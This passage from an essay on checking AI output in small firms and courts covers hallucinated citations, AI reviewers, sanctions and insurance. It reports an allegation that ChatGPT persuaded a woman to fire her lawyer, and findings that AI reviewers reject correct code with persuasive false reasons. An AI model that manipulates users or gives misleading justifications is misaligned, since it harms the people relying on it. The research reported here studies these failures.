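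Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model configurations on real citations, some of them altered. When Verma swapped in a different case, the models noticed 93 to 100 percent of the time. When only the page number changed, they caught 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs, because they tended to accept any passage on the right topic. On briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 82 percent of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the good citations. In a brief with 40 citations, one of them to the wrong page, it would flag about six. Checking those six instead of all 40 would save a solo lawyer most of an afternoon, but about one time in five the wrong citation would not be among them.

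Newer tools do more than look up citations. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces a free checker that also tests whether each case supports the argument, and takes about eight minutes per document. Its makers tried it on 26 court filings known to contain false citations, but the announcement does not report how many it caught.

### Asking a second AI

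A second chatbot is the cheapest reviewer a small firm can get, and it is available at any hour. How much it adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two systems misses 20 percent of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 4 percent get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20 percent still do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family come close to missing the same errors, since they learned from the same data in the same way.

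*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests AI review on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent.

A different reviewer helped, but a document that had passed both reviews still contained two errors on average. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did about as well as the mixed pair, so Song could not show that the difference between the models was the reason. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude reviewing itself, so a firm that relies on free versions may not get this benefit. The errors were also planted, so the experiment can't show how much harder it may be for a model to spot its own natural mistakes.

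Stronger models may find more errors but be less useful for checking each other's work. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

Asking the model again does not replace having someone who can check the work. In an earlier experiment by Song, extra rounds of review by the same model raised false alarms by 62 percent and found no more real errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also warns that more detailed instructions can lead models to reject correct code and give persuasive reasons for doing so. A single request for a security review improved the freelancers' code, but they were programmers who could judge the suggestions. Ruth would have to guess which of the eight suggested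 corrections to her safety procedure to accept.

She could improve her odds by giving the reviewer something to compare the procedure with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that a reviewer with only the finished work can check it only against itself. With the regulator's checklist, a second AI could notice that the procedure omits a required step. But if the forklift route appears in neither document, both AIs will miss it.

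### Experts that many small firms share

An outside expert who visits a factory can see hazards, such as a forklift, firsthand. In the United States, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, funds free and confidential visits by safety consultants to small businesses. The consultants do not issue fines, but the owner must agree to fix any serious hazard they find. Trade associations, legal aid offices and large customers offer similar arrangements, in which one expert serves many organizations that could not each hire one.

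Evaluations from before generative AI suggest that this can work. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018) offered a year of subsidized consulting to 150 firms chosen at random from 432 small and medium-sized firms in the Mexican state of Puebla. Five years later those firms employed more people than the others. The consultants spent hours with each owner every week, so they could learn the business and push back on bad choices, which the Kenyan AI adviser could not do.

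Legal aid has produced more mixed results. Around 2012, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy ran two trials with Massachusetts tenants facing eviction. All the tenants could get limited help, such as instruction in filling out forms, and a randomly chosen half were also offered a lawyer for the whole case. In one court, about two thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. In the other court, the offer made no clear difference, perhaps because that court did more to help tenants without lawyers. Chatbots now give everyone roughly the same help with forms, but in the first court, at least, that help did not replace a lawyer who handled the whole case.

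Consultants and inspectors can visit only a small share of firms each year. Experts can reach more firms if they check the tool instead of each firm's documents. The public defenders who asked NotebookLM 100 questions were testing it for their own use, but a bar association could run a test for all its members. If a careful test took an expert 40 hours at $150 an hour, it would cost $6,000, or $6 per member for an association of 1,000. The association could then tell its members which tasks the tool does badly.

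The association would have to repeat such a test with every new model, and the test can't detect what a member forgot to tell the AI. A wrong verdict from the association would reach every member, as a faulty template would.

Large customers can check their suppliers, as car makers do, but a roofer who works for homeowners has no such customer.

### Do penalties make people check?

Courts rely mainly on holding filers responsible for what they submit. American lawyers who sign a filing already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512 that lawyers who use generative AI must understand its limits and verify its work to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Pennsylvania may go further, since a committee advising the state's Supreme Court wants to keep inaccurate and fabricated information out of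 court filings (Couloumbis, 2026, *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*).

The penalties vary widely. A lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* paid $2,500. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. When a judge ends a case this way, the client also loses, despite having done nothing wrong.

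When judges catch people without lawyers misusing AI, they seldom fine them. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 such people whom American courts had fined since mid-2023, more than half of them in the few months before the article. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the number of American cases in Charlotin's database at 1,058 in June, about 60 percent of them involving self-represented litigants.

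There is little sign that sanctions alone have reduced the errors. Fabricated citations became far more common after the well-publicized punishment in *Mata v. Avianca*, and one federal court, quoted by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, raised its penalty because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." In Britain, Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) gave the total as of early September, and by October it had reached 100. New cases in Charlotin's database did fall during 2026, but he attributes the decline to better models. Nobody knows how many lawyers began checking citations because they had read about a colleague's fine. If Pennsylvania adopts its rule, researchers could compare filings there and in neighboring states before and after the change.

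Fines may have done so little because, on average, they cost a lawyer less than checking citations does. Suppose checking 30 citations by hand takes a solo lawyer three hours that could be billed at $200 each, and skipping the check leads to a $5,000 fine once in 200 briefs. The check then costs $600 per brief, and the fine costs $25 on average. Many lawyers will check anyway for fear of losing a client or a license, but the fine alone would have to reach $120,000 to persuade them. If a free lookup tool cuts the check to ten minutes, the cost falls to about $33, which changes the lawyer's incentives far more than doubling the fine would.

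A duty to review AI output can also fail when a qualified person is available. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers were responsible for a Delaware brief with invented authorities, and that the local one said the filing had arrived at the last minute. The firm in *Leiske v. Kidd* filed false quotations even though the lawyer in the case chaired its AI subcommittee. Brinsa notes that the firm also had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. A rule requiring review therefore can't guarantee that anyone does it well.

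### What insurers might require

Insurers can impose conditions that a regulator lacks the staff to enforce. An insurer that pays for a firm's accidents or mistakes has a reason to ask how the firm checks its AI's work, and to charge more if it doesn't. Cyber insurers already ask many small firms whether they require a second step to log in, the kind of simple protection the NCSC recommends.

Insurers can refuse to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An owner who doesn't read the renewal papers may learn only after an accident that the firm has no cover for harm caused by an AI-written procedure. Lawyers' malpractice policies also commonly exclude court fines. An exclusion leaves the loss with the firm, or with the injured person if the firm can't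 pay, and it improves the firm's work only if the owner learns about it and changes something. A discount for firms that use a tested tool or accept a consultant's visit would give a weak firm a reason to check its work and a way to do it. It would also give insurers the claims data to test whether the checks work.

### Protecting the public or closing small firms

The case against review duties is that they cost small organizations more per worker. If an outside engineer charges $1,500 to review a safety manual, a firm with 500 workers pays $3 per worker and Ruth's firm pays $150. Some small firms would drop the work or close, and their customers might not find better help. A tenant whose solo lawyer gives up eviction cases will probably face the landlord with a chatbot and no lawyer. A clinic without a doctor would stop using AI if a doctor had to approve every suggestion.

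The people who bear the burden of bad work mostly did not choose to. The New York lawyers who uncovered the false citations had to do someone else's checking, and patients who take an untested drug cannot inspect the factory. If a business can survive only by leaving its mistakes for others to find, its prices are low partly because those people bear that burden.

Evidence from workplace safety suggests that enforcement does not have to close small firms. California's safety regulator chooses some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, so researchers can fairly compare inspected firms with similar ones that were not inspected. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected firms relative to the others, with no detectable loss of jobs or increase in the risk of closing. But most of those firms were probably larger than Ruth's,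 and the inspectors enforced rules that already existed. Owners also learn what is wrong from an inspection, but not from a requirement to have documents reviewed.

The objection about cost is therefore much stronger against rules that require a particular kind of person than against rules that require a particular check. Every filer, even one without a lawyer, can be required to confirm that the cited cases exist, which takes a few minutes. Requiring a qualified engineer to approve a lockout procedure is expensive, but a machinist could lose a hand if the procedure is wrong, so it makes more sense to subsidize the engineer than to drop the requirement.

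Duties could also fall on the companies that sell the AI, which have expertise their customers lack. Bloomberg Government reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI for practicing law without a license, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. If courts accept that argument, AI companies will have a reason to build in checks that customers don't have to remember to run. They may also refuse to answer legal questions, which would most hurt people who have no lawyer to ask.
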